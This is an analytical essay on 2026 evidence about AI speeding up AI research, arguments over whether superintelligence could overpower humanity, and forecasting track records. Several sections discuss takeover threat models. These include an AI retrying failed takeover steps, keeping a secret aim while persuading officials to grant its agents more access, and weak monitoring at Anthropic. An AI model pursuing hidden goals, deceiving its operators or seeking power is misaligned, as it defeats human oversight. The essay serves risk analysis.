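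METR guesses that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, 80% of the increase is 0.72, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7. The figure for all developers implies that AI alone would have raised it to only about 1.3.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thinks factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about the cause. One named hiring as probably the biggest factor, and another favoured a non-AI explanation that Anthropic redacted. In informal Slack polls, employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treats this as very loose evidence, and the 2025 trial supports treating it that way.

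So far AI has mostly helped people do research. METR reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers described "signs of life".

Readers can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid speeding up other AI developers. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded that the redactions made the work harder to check, but said many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

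METR's and Anthropic's motives therefore matter more here than they would for a computer-checked proof. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, note that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations. But it depends on companies for access, and acknowledges that it could lose some of that access by criticising redactions. Anthropic was planning to go public later that month, and investors might welcome news that its research was speeding up. But its chief executive was asking the industry to slow down, and a finding of rapid acceleration invites regulation. Readers should be less confident in METR's conclusion than METR can be, though none of this suggests that the conclusion is wrong.

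### What Anthropic told the public

METR also compared Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the company added in the private version that the overall speed-up plausibly did exceed a factor of 2. METR calculated from figures in that version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up by a factor of 1.97.

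Under Anthropic's safety policy, progress counts as dramatically accelerated once it is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

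This was an improvement on Anthropic's February report, which relied on a staff survey. METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". The February report also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of the research itself. By October, METR's best guess was that this was happening.

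### Other explanations for the faster pace

METR's estimate of 1.9 comes from comparing one company before and after a date, so anything else that changed around that date could have caused the difference. In a comment added to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024) after METR's assessment came out, the blogger nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's models had a very similar break in trend in 2024. Their scores on Epoch's index began rising about twice as fast around the time OpenAI introduced reasoning models, then continued in a roughly straight line. Anthropic's models showed no such break until late 2025. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's break, because agents weren't good enough then. Anthropic's break may therefore be the same gain from large-scale reasoning training, a year later.

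If that is right, Anthropic's faster pace came mostly from a training method that humans invented, and METR's finding is poor evidence of a feedback loop. It would also explain why the acceleration is only 1.4 times when METR includes other developers, some of whom had sped up earlier. But Anthropic released a model with reasoning training, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, eight months before the break, so the explanation works only if the company scaled up that training much later. METR also saw internal evidence that nostalgebraist did not, and still attributed most of the current acceleration to AI.

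A second possibility is that Anthropic made one big jump. Its Mythos models are a new family that scores far above earlier models, and Mowshowitz acknowledges that the public models alone could fit a single step at Mythos with no change of pace. That explanation is hard to defend once the unreleased models are included, because their scores keep rising quickly after the step. But a smaller acceleration could have accompanied a jump. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph with Claude's help and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a pace 1.63 times the old one fits quite well. If the change of pace begins ten weeks after an early version of Mythos, the figure is 1.69.

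These alternatives lower the estimate without eliminating the acceleration. They also show that a graph of perhaps two dozen models reveals little about causes. Companies could learn much more by taking AI away from some research teams for a month, though METR's experience with developers suggests this would be unpopular.

### Cotra's extrapolation

Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues in three steps that if AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must be speeding up researchers by much more than that.

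1. Progress comes from better algorithms and from more training compute. The growth of compute has not sped up, so algorithms must account for the whole acceleration. If the two used to contribute equally, algorithms must now improve three times as fast for the total to double. Cotra uses a range of two to three times, to allow for doubt about the size of the speed-up and AI's share in it.
2. Better algorithms come from researchers' labour and from compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so that output rises with the square root of labour. Algorithms that improve two to three times as fast then require four to nine times the labour.
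3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, and the number of human researchers isn't growing any faster than before. AI's contribution therefore has to keep rising just to maintain the new pace. Cotra guesses that it is now worth about a tenfold speed-up of every researcher.

She means that researchers do everything ten times faster, as if they lived ten days for each day that passes outside. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve less, because people get in each other's way.

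The first two steps are very sensitive to the starting figure. The table is based on the assumptions that compute and algorithms used to contribute equally and that AI caused the whole speed-up.

| Overall pace, compared with before | Pace of algorithmic progress needed | Speed-up of researchers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| 1.4 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 1.9 | 2.8 | 7.8 |
| 3 | 5 | 25 |

METR would not be surprised by either the first or the last row. The results depend just as much on the choice of a square root. If labour counts for 70% of research and experiments for 30%, the 7.8 in the third row falls to about 4, and if the shares are reversed, it rises to about 31.

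Cotra notes that her tenfold estimate is close to the 12 times that Anthropic's staff report. This supports her estimate less than it seems to, because self-reports have been far off. In April, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called it very unlikely that Anthropic's models were speeding up all its employees' work even fourfold. Cotra and Redwood could both be right, since the models improved a lot in the following six months, but researchers' speed would have had to rise very quickly.

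The extrapolation, which Cotra calls naive, is that better AI will speed up research further, which will produce better AI sooner. It implies superintelligence within a year. Suppose research starts at twice the old pace, and the pace doubles again with each block of progress that would once have taken a year. The next block takes six months, the one after that three months, then six weeks, and the whole infinite series takes twelve months. But if each block instead raises the pace by the same amount, from 2 to 3 to 4 times the old one, the next three blocks take 13 months, which would be very fast progress but not an explosion.

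The published data don't clearly favour the first pattern. METR describes the period since October 2025 with a straight line of about 29 points a year on the index, up from about 15. If the pace itself were doubling, the line would curve. Cotra's third step could explain why it doesn't. AI's contribution may have been growing while ideas became harder to find, which cancelled out the growth. If so, the loop has so far been just strong enough to hold progress at its new speed. dprkay suspects that the pace rose during 2026 from about 1.5 to about 2 times the old one, which would look more like compounding, but there are too few models to tell.

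Another year of scores may not settle the question either. By October 2027, the index would rise by 29 points at a steady pace and by about 42 if the pace doubled smoothly over the year. Both figures fall within METR's current interval for the slope, which runs from roughly 23 to 43 points a year. Anthropic's models are also getting close to full marks on many of its benchmarks, which leaves less room to measure further gains.

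Costs could also slow the compounding. dprkay notes that by mid-August, the tenth of OpenAI's researchers who used AI most were each using at least $7,500 worth a day, twice as much as five weeks earlier. Three more doublings would bring that to $60,000 a day, or about $15 million per researcher a year, counting only working days. Even if the true cost is a tenth of the list price, no company can keep doubling its spending for long unless the AI gets cheaper to run.

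Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, is more cautious than Cotra and divides the loop into three stages: better AI must provide more research labour, more labour must lead to more research, and more research must produce better AI. Davidson thinks METR's findings are strong evidence about the first stage, since AI seems to have added far more labour than expected given how much its scores rose. The third stage looks slightly stronger than Davidson had thought.

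The findings are much weaker evidence about the second stage. They count against the most extreme form of the compute bottleneck, because AI labour could not have doubled Anthropic's pace if researchers could achieve almost nothing without extra compute. They don't test the more moderate view that compute will cap progress at several times its present speed. As Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration in the next year. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of several specific bottlenecks, and a limit reached in two years would still be early enough to prevent an explosion. Davidson concludes that accelerating progress has become more likely but that it "could still go either way".

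Cotra's calculation seems to be a good argument that AI is already doing a lot of research work, if METR is right about the overall pace. It is a much weaker argument about next year, because progress then depends on how well the returns to research hold up at speeds nobody has yet observed.

### The claim that self-improvement levels off

*Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, late November 2025) argues that there is no feedback loop to extrapolate. According to the paper, every experiment designed to test recursive self-improvement has produced modest gains over one or two cycles and then rapidly plateaued. This is a direct rebuttal of the intelligence explosion, and unlike many rebuttals, it appeals to evidence.

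The evidence is thin, however. The main example is OpenAI's o1 and o3 models, whose performance, according to El Louadi, stops improving after two to four additional steps of reasoning. This limits how much one model gains by thinking longer about a question. In recursive self-improvement, a model helps to build its successor, and it may still do that well despite this limit.

Two graphs are used to support the broader claim that progress comes from money and compute. The first shows progress continuing smoothly, with no sign of acceleration. But El Louadi calculated its line by applying a scaling law to the growth of training compute, so it can't show AI contributing to research even if AI does. The second shows research spending rising from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion a year while annual gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. By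 then the best models were scoring around 90%, so they had only about 10 points left to gain.

El Louadi had better evidence for saying that humans had produced every major new design between 2023 and 2025, and that no AI had improved itself in a sustained way without them. METR's finding that AI still can't make the most important contributions on its own suggests that the second point was still true in October 2026. Later evidence fits less well with the claim that humans control every input. The paper's latest data come from the third quarter of 2025, just before Anthropic's pace changed, and METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause that change.

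It is still unclear whether the gains will level off. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI only by October 2026, and other factors probably mattered more before then. Anthropic may therefore have gone through only one or two cycles in which AI did much of the work of building its successor, which is as long as El Louadi says the gains should last. If the pace falls back during 2027 while compute keeps growing as before, the paper's prediction will have been right, but for better reasons than the ones it gave. If several more generations arrive at the present speed or faster, the pattern it describes will have failed to hold at the scale that matters.

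## Whether greater capability would be enough to threaten humanity

Even if AI becomes better than any person at research, engineering and planning, it might still be unable to overpower humanity. Several sceptics take this position, so they can accept the measured trends in AI capability, and even superintelligence, without concluding that humanity is in danger.

### Ball's argument that superintelligence would be weak

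Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote the essay *2023* in 2026 about views he had formed three years earlier. In it, he expects people to build machines more intelligent than themselves, probably within a decade, and defines intelligence as the ability to find patterns in data. He complains that people who worry about AI credit superintelligence with whatever ability their scenario requires, on the grounds that it is superintelligent.

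Ball is thinking mainly of Yudkowsky, who has claimed that a superintelligence could work out the theory of relativity from a few film frames of a falling apple. Yudkowsky has also suggested that a superintelligence might develop molecular machines and use them to take over the world. Ball says that if he believed an AI could do this almost overnight, he would support a ban on AI development too.

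Ball explains his reasoning with the example of a dry planet that is about to gain an atmosphere and rain. A superintelligence might predict roughly where water will collect, but Ball thinks it couldn't work out exactly where every river and lake will be in 50 years any faster than the planet would form them. This limit is called computational irreducibility, and Reason's review of Yudkowsky and Soares also relied on it. Ball expects it to apply to cells, ecosystems and economies too. Better models of these systems come from experiments, which take time and money however intelligent the experimenter is.

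A highly intelligent AI might also lack the knowledge it needs. Ball doubts that a child raised by Aristotle who grew up to have an IQ of 1,000 would have invented all of modern science, because nobody in ancient Greece had collected the necessary observations. Much of today's knowledge is out of reach too. Taiwanese law forbids the chipmaker TSMC to publish some of what it knows, and some of its expertise exists only in how its employees work together, so no single employee could write it down.

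Ball concludes that an AI would fail to take over the world even if it wanted to and faced no special safeguards. It would need capital, have to deal with systems it couldn't predict, lack knowledge that people had deliberately hidden, and repeatedly encounter procedures that humans oversee. No single obstacle is decisive, in his view, but the combination makes existential risk "highly unlikely". This is a direct rebuttal, but it doesn't cover every catastrophe, and Ball accepts that people may use AI to do catastrophic harm.

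The argument from combination depends on whether the AI can retry steps that fail. Suppose, using invented figures, that a takeover has 20 steps and the AI has a 90% chance of completing each. It would complete all 20 only 12% of the time. If it could try each step twice, and the attempts were independent, its chance at each step would rise to 99% and its chance of completing all 20 to 82%. Ball's obstacles therefore protect us mainly if failure makes it hard to try again. An AI that loses a contract can bid for another, but it may not get a second chance if its operators catch it deceiving them.

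### Being better than the opposition

*It's Time to Take Existential Risk from AI Seriously*, a reply to Ball, accepts that a superintelligence would not be omniscient. It argues that an AI only has to handle complicated situations better than people do, and that people reshape the world without predicting it exactly. If nobody can predict something, such as where rivers will run, that handicaps people as well as the AI.

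Complexity may not handicap humanity and AI equally, though. Humanity already controls the power stations, armies and factories, so it wins if nothing much changes. A challenger needs a long plan to succeed, and unpredictable events upset long plans. A weaker version of Ball's point therefore holds, in which complexity gives the defender an advantage that a sufficiently capable attacker might overcome.

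A good answer to the example of Aristotle's pupil is that an AI could learn from most of humanity's published research. Some important discoveries came from connecting fields that specialists had kept apart. Darwin arrived at natural selection after reading Thomas Malthus on population, and Google's founders ranked web pages by treating links like academic citations. An AI that had read widely across fields could look for such connections systematically. Many of its ideas would still need testing, which can be slow. Darwin spent about 20 years gathering evidence for natural selection.

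The number of AI copies matters as much as the quality of any one mind. By the reply's rough estimate, 10,000 copies running at ten times human speed would do 274 years of work in a day. That is their combined total, and each copy would have only ten days' worth of thinking time. The copies could search a huge number of possibilities at once, but they would complete a chain of reasoning in which each step depends on the last only ten times as fast as a person.

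The reply's evidence on secrets is that at least eight Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and that TSMC caught nine engineers photographing confidential process diagrams in 2025. These cases show that secret documents leak, but they are weaker evidence about knowledge that nobody has written down. Even with its spies, the Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years after the United States did. The reply's evidence about capital is weaker still. An AI agent called Truth Terminal built up more than $1 million in cryptocurrency by promoting a token on social media, but that sum would buy only about one day's electricity for a one-gigawatt data centre at wholesale prices.

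A reader commenting on Ball's essay raises a more difficult challenge, arguing that predicting every river on a planet is far harder than anything a takeover requires. The takeover in "AI 2027" needed only ordinary politics, a large industrial build-up and biological weapons. People already run an economy that can build the world's most complicated chip-making machines, so no law of nature stops a machine from doing the same. The reader asks Ball to name the economically useful tasks AI will never manage, and agrees that if there are any, a takeover is unlikely because the AI couldn't keep itself running afterwards. The two sides therefore come close to agreeing that the answer depends on whether AI could run an industrial economy without people.

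### Grace on individual and collective power

Grace doubts that one person is the right comparison for AI. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to fetch a pot of water, while a person of average ability today can order drinks from across the ocean. The difference comes from knowledge that millions of people have accumulated and from institutions that let them cooperate. An AI slightly more intelligent than any human would therefore be slightly better than one contributor to that knowledge. The Manhattan Project took about 100,000 people several years, even though they included the mathematician John von Neumann.

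Greater intelligence also seems to give individuals only modestly more power. Grace cites estimates that people with an IQ of 130 earn roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than average. She also notes that elephants don't control gnats, despite being more intelligent. AI systems may have no legal rights, and if companies own them and sell their work, the owners receive the income.

Ten thousand copies of an AI working at ten times human speed would match the size of the Manhattan Project's workforce, but they could replace only its scientists, not the much larger number of people who built and operated its plants. Grace wrote in 2022 that the total amount of AI labour was an open empirical question. Chan and colleagues later estimated that OpenAI's chips could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, which suggests that a shortage of thinking is unlikely to hold AI back.

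It is harder to say whether those copies could act together for their own ends. Grace guesses that AI would be better than people at coordinating and at absorbing what humanity has written. If so, the importance of collective power is a reason for more worry. She also compares AI with corporations, which can do far more than any individual and pursue goals that differ from the public's, but haven't destroyed us. However, corporations consist of people who can resign, refuse orders or talk to the police. An organisation made of AI copies would have no such members unless some copies had different goals from the rest.

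Grace adds that the fair comparison is between an AI acting on its own and people who have the best AI tools. If the tools improve as fast as the independent systems, the gap may stay small. This argument holds while people still contribute something themselves. Once they can do no better than follow the tool's advice, their safety depends on whether they can trust the tool, which depends on its goals.

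### Slow adoption and control over access

The computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), accept that AI capabilities will probably keep rising indefinitely. But they deny that capability has to turn into power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. People can decide which systems an AI may use, give it only the access its task requires, monitor it, and install automatic cut-offs. Kapoor and Narayanan expect customers to demand many of these controls, because badly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to make business sense.

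They also expect adoption to take a long time, because companies must turn models into products, people must learn to use them, and institutions must change their rules. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), their follow-up, reports that fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users used its reasoning models on any given day almost a year after release. The share of American doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% to 12% between 2023 and 2024. The guide argues that a system can't remove such limits by improving its own design, because they lie outside the AI.

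These figures are good evidence that release and use differ, but they come from 2025 or earlier, and adoption has been much faster in some places. Programmers at AI companies already rely heavily on AI, and faster adoption would raise capability further most in AI research. The guide acknowledges that its thesis is more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement happens.

Slow adoption also delays AI's power without capping it. Electricity took decades to spread through factories but eventually powered nearly all of them. Kapoor and Narayanan don't try to predict what comes after the world they describe, so their case is mainly about speed. Ball imagines a future model, Claude 10, so deeply embedded in critical infrastructure and large organisations that Americans can hardly picture life without it. He counts AI's need for access and capital among the obstacles, but by then people would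 have given it much of both. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Kapoor and Narayanan, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies.

Control over access is a different kind of limit. The guide says that many limits on AI's power "are (and should be)" external, which mixes a prediction with a recommendation. A limit that holds only as long as people enforce it belongs with premise 5, which is about whether anybody will stop the AI. Such a limit may be an excellent reason to expect humanity to survive, but it doesn't show that AI couldn't become powerful if people relaxed their controls to save money or win a war. Kapoor and Narayanan explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis, so they don't address the field where governments have the strongest reason to give AI power.

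In May 2026 they also conceded that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI. They were discussing human attackers, but the same would apply to an AI acting against its owners, if it could gain access. They rely instead on society's defences, which AI can also strengthen.

### Persuasion

An AI without hands or legal rights could still get a lot done by persuading people to act for it. Kapoor and Narayanan predicted in 2025 that AI would not be meaningfully better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. Fast calculation lets machines far outperform people at chess, but they think skilled people are already close to the limit that chance sets on how well anyone can persuade.

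Experiments on AI persuasion can easily fail to test whether AI could threaten humanity. Kapoor and Narayanan criticise the study *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, in which researchers asked some participants only whether they believed a claim after talking to an AI. Other participants stood to lose something small, such as a £20 bonus they could give to charity. People often give to charity without any pressure, so an AI that persuades them to donate might still fail to talk anyone into a dangerous act.

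The two made the same prediction about forecasting political events. Scott Alexander replied that evolution never selected people for accurate forecasting, so there is no reason to think they have reached the limit. The guide answers that human skill comes from training and tools, not biology, and that a trained team with fairly simple software can get almost everything out of the available data. That answer is reasonable for forecasting, where missing information limits everyone. It is less convincing for persuasion, because a company could train an AI on millions of conversations, while a human persuader learns from one at a time.

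An AI with a secret aim would have a further handicap. A chatbot trying to turn its users against an economic policy without their noticing, for example, would have to wait for them to mention the policy, and it couldn't argue hard without revealing its aim. But an AI could keep its aim secret and still argue openly for something that served that aim, such as by telling a company it would save money by giving its AI agents more access.

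Kapoor and Narayanan's prediction could therefore be right and still offer little protection, since an official who hands over control to an AI will usually think the decision is sensible. Some people take risks with AI without any persuasion. *It's Time to Take Existential Risk from AI Seriously* cites a 2026 survey in which 48% of employees admitted putting sensitive company or customer information into chatbots. Being careless with data is much less serious than giving up control, but it suggests that people don't treat a useful AI as an opponent.

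The average effect of AI persuasion can also be a poor guide to its danger. If everyone used the same chatbot, it could decide a close referendum by shifting the vote one percentage point, though rival chatbots arguing the other way might cancel out the shift. Gaining control of an important system might require persuading only one person, and an average over thousands of volunteers is little help in predicting how the most easily persuaded administrator would respond, or how a colleague who checks that administrator's decisions would.

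### Security flaws found, fixed and exploited

AI has already found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, so computer security is a good place to look for evidence of its real-world power. Whether finding these flaws helps attackers or defenders depends on how many people fix and how many attackers exploit.

Such figures are easy to misread, because the share of flaws that attackers exploit can stay the same while the number rises. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people record 50,000 flaws in one year and attackers exploit 1% of them, or 500. If AI doubles the number recorded the next year and the share stays at 1%, attackers exploit 1,000. The number exploited doesn't measure damage either, since one flaw in a widely used program can matter more than a thousand in obscure ones.

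Kapoor and Narayanan argued that AI would help defenders, who can search their own software for flaws and repair them before anyone attacks. Their example is Google, which added language models to its tools for testing open-source software and found potential flaws more effectively than with older methods. They warned that if developers make models useless for finding flaws, defenders will lose these tools while determined attackers train their own. In May 2026 they added that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare. That head start might be short, since they also think hostile states can match the best models within months.

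Slow adoption could hurt defenders. If AI finds 1,000 flaws a month in a set of programs and their maintainers can repair only 200, the backlog grows by 800 a month. Someone has to write each repair, test it and persuade users to install it, while an attacker needs only the flaw. The institutional delays that keep AI from transforming the economy also keep defenders from fixing the flaws it finds. AI could shorten some of those delays by writing and testing the repairs, which may return the advantage to defenders.

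AI is finding these flaws in software that people use, which is evidence against the view that rising scores have no effect outside the laboratory. It does not show that AI could overpower humanity, because controlling a country's power stations and banks would take much more than finding flaws.

### Why METR judged the risk low

Anthropic concluded that, as of July 2026, the risk of its models causing a catastrophe by acting against the company's intentions was low. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026) agreed as a best guess, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It put much less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and on the training meant to give the models good goals.

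METR called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR's doubts matter here because Kapoor and Narayanan count monitoring among the main ways of keeping a capable AI from gaining power, and Anthropic has more expertise in it than most of the companies that will use AI.

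A sceptic can fairly cite METR's judgement as evidence that present models fall short of the dangerous level. But the argument that models are safe because they are weak becomes less convincing as they become more capable. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 1% chance that a model is capable enough to cause a catastrophe, a 30% chance that it has bad enough goals to try, and a 30% chance that the safeguards then fail. The total risk is 0.09%. If the chance that the model is capable enough rises to 50% and nothing else changes, the total risk rises to 4.5%, which is 50 times as high. The increase could be greater, because a more capable model may also be better at defeating safeguards.

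Both sides' arguments therefore depend heavily on how much more capable AI becomes. Someone who expects the risk to stay low as models improve has to believe either that alignment and safeguards will become much better than METR found them, or that the world limits what even a very capable AI can do. METR's review doesn't support the second belief, because it attributes the low risk to what the models of July 2026 couldn't yet do.

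### What would show that a ceiling exists

A ceiling on real-world power would show up as a widening gap between ability and results. Models would keep improving at research, programming and planning, while their success at getting what they want from an uncooperative world levelled off. Each of the proposed limits suggests something to look for:

| Proposed limit | Evidence for a ceiling | Evidence against it |
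|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable systems | New models stop getting better at running businesses in real markets | They keep pulling further ahead of skilled people with ordinary software |
| Tacit knowledge | Rich newcomers with the best AI still can't match TSMC without hiring its staff | A newcomer catches up within a couple of years |
| Slow experiments | Developing a new drug or material takes nearly as long as before, even in automated laboratories | The total time falls several-fold |
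| Resistance to persuasion | New models are no better than old ones at getting people to do things that cost them something | The effect grows with each generation |

Researchers would have to change the model while keeping its budget and permissions the same. Otherwise they might mistake a company's decision to restrict its AI for a natural limit, or extra money for extra ability. They would also have to test large groups of copies, because 10,000 copies dividing up the work may overcome a limit that holds for one. The people opposing the AI should have good AI tools of their own, as they would in a real conflict.

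A plateau in AI's capabilities would rebut the claim only if it were low enough to keep AI from threatening humanity. If AI's persuasiveness levelled off at twice that of the best human campaigner, it would still exceed that of the demagogues who have taken over countries. A limit on one route to power would also leave others open. AI might gain control of an economy that people had come to depend on it to run, even if it never learned to persuade officials. A sceptic who argues from limits therefore needs to show either one that applies to every route or a separate one for each.

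AI's dependence on human labour, which Blake Richards and colleagues also stressed, is the best candidate for a limit on every route. As long as people maintain the power lines and build the chips, an AI that killed everyone would soon stop working. Observers can track how much of the supply chain for chips and electricity runs without people, and the poor record of household robots suggests that AI still depends heavily on human labour. But this limit protects only against extinction caused by an AI that acts to preserve itself. It wouldn't stop a human group from using AI to kill on a large scale, or an AI from taking control while keeping people at work, since human rulers have always depended on the labour of the people they ruled.

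## Forecasting records, expert surveys and attempts to find what would change minds

Much of the evidence that would settle these disputes won't exist for years. In the meantime, people often decide whom to believe by looking at who has been right so far or what experts in general expect.

### The tournament of 2022

From June to October 2022, 169 people took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, forecasting threats to humanity up to 2100. Some were experts in fields such as AI, nuclear war or pandemics. Others were superforecasters, people with outstanding records of predicting events over short periods. The tournament had 172 questions, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 whose answers are now known. On AI, both groups had thought the actual outcomes unlikely:

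| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| The best score on MATH, a test of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The best score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| The best score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

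The olympiad result came in July 2025. If these four results were independent evidence, they would favour the experts' view of AI progress over the superforecasters' by about 65 to 1. But they probably all reflect the same thing, that language models improved faster than expected. In that case the ratio is closer to that of the two groups' average forecasts, about 2.5 to 1.

The forecasters weren't too cautious about technology in general. They greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air by 2024 and how cheap green hydrogen would be. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups did worse than a simple rule that extended existing trends, and even the median forecast of the whole group didn't beat it. That gives some support to forecasting AI by extrapolation, although many of the questions were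 about things that change slowly.

*Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of wiping out humanity by 2100, while the median expert gave it 3%. Accuracy on the 38 short-run questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-term risk.

### Kokotajlo's two scenarios

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Daniel Kokotajlo published "What 2026 Looks Like", a year-by-year story about AI. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander says it reads like a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the next four years. Alexander later wrote "AI 2027" with Kokotajlo, but Williams, who leans towards scepticism, also thinks the scenario has held up surprisingly well. Kokotajlo foresaw models that reason in steps, training runs costing $100 million and American limits on AI chip exports.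 He was less accurate about society, expecting AI-driven propaganda and censorship to split the internet into separate political territories.

This is an impressive record, though people talk about Kokotajlo partly because he turned out to be right. Many others wrote about AI's future in 2021, and somebody was likely to do well by chance. But luck explains one correct date better than it explains a detailed story with many correct parts.

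Kokotajlo's second scenario, *AI 2027* (2025), written with Alexander and colleagues, is more specific. It describes AI that fully automates coding early in 2027 and superintelligence by the end of that year. They later added a note that 2027 was their most likely year, not their median. The two can differ because a forecaster might give 2027 a 20% chance, more than any other single year, and still think it 60% likely that the date is later. Lifland, a coauthor, says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing.

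The AI Futures Project has publicly graded its own predictions, mainly in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). The table also includes results from its August 2026 update and from Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026).

| Prediction in "AI 2027" | What happened |
|---|---|
| 85% on the coding test SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company earns $18 billion a year in 2025 | OpenAI reached about $20 billion |
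| Leading company is worth $500 billion in June 2025 | OpenAI was, by October |
| Leading company is three to nine months ahead of its rivals | Two months at most |
| China's government merges the country's AI projects in mid-2026 | No sign of it |
| China's best models are about six months behind | About seven months |
| Largest AI company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026 | Anthropic earned about $65 billion |

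In February 2026 the authors concluded that AI was progressing at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that pace, the events the scenario places in 2027 would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. The 65% figure is an average across categories, and averaging the individual predictions instead gave 75%. By August their estimate was 70–90%.

Their forecasts have moved in both directions. The first two rows below come from a joint statement with their critics, and the next two from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Strong AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that can do virtually everything top humans can, but faster and more cheaply. An automated coder is an AI so good that a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

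| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Strong AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | Strong AGI | 2030 | 2035 |
| Start of 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |

The biggest change came on 10 November 2026, in response to METR's finding that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless people deliberately slow down. They mean AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given this an even chance of happening before 2029. The update also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028.

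Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the group's model had put the chance of AI speeding up progress by November as much as METR's figures imply at under 4%. If METR is right, the pace of AI progress surprised even forecasters with a reputation for alarm. But METR's estimate is very uncertain, and a forecast that changes this much after one report could change back after the next. Cotra made a similar jump after a single time-horizon result in February, and she went too far.

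### Missed predictions on both sides

Sceptics' predictions are harder to grade, because few of them include a date or a probability. Alexander traces Pinker's doubts about further improvement from 2019, the year of GPT-2, to 2023. In 2022 Pinker doubted that larger models would stop making the kind of mistakes Marcus had found in GPT-3's arithmetic, but GPT-4 soon stopped making them. In 2023 he pointed out that chatbots couldn't work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and added, "I doubt it will improve exponentially".

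Pinker clearly underestimated how quickly such blunders would disappear. His remark about exponential improvement is harder to call wrong, because the rate of improvement depends on how ability is measured. Alexander also chose the quotations to win an argument, so they aren't a fair sample of Pinker's views.

Marcus was more clearly wrong about mathematics. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people to predict AI's success in the field, and Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". Fourteen months later, as Todd notes, AI solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, the most famous open questions in mathematics. But Marcus was right to doubt Elon Musk's 2024 prediction that AI would be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025, and he offered to bet Musk $1 million against it.

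AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists Musk's forecast among four prominent misses, all too optimistic about AI. The others are that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021, that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, and that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The one hit it lists is the forecast of the olympiad medal. Todd, looking at the past 18 months, finds instead that almost everyone underestimated AI and that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. Developments the leaders expected within six months took six to 18 months.

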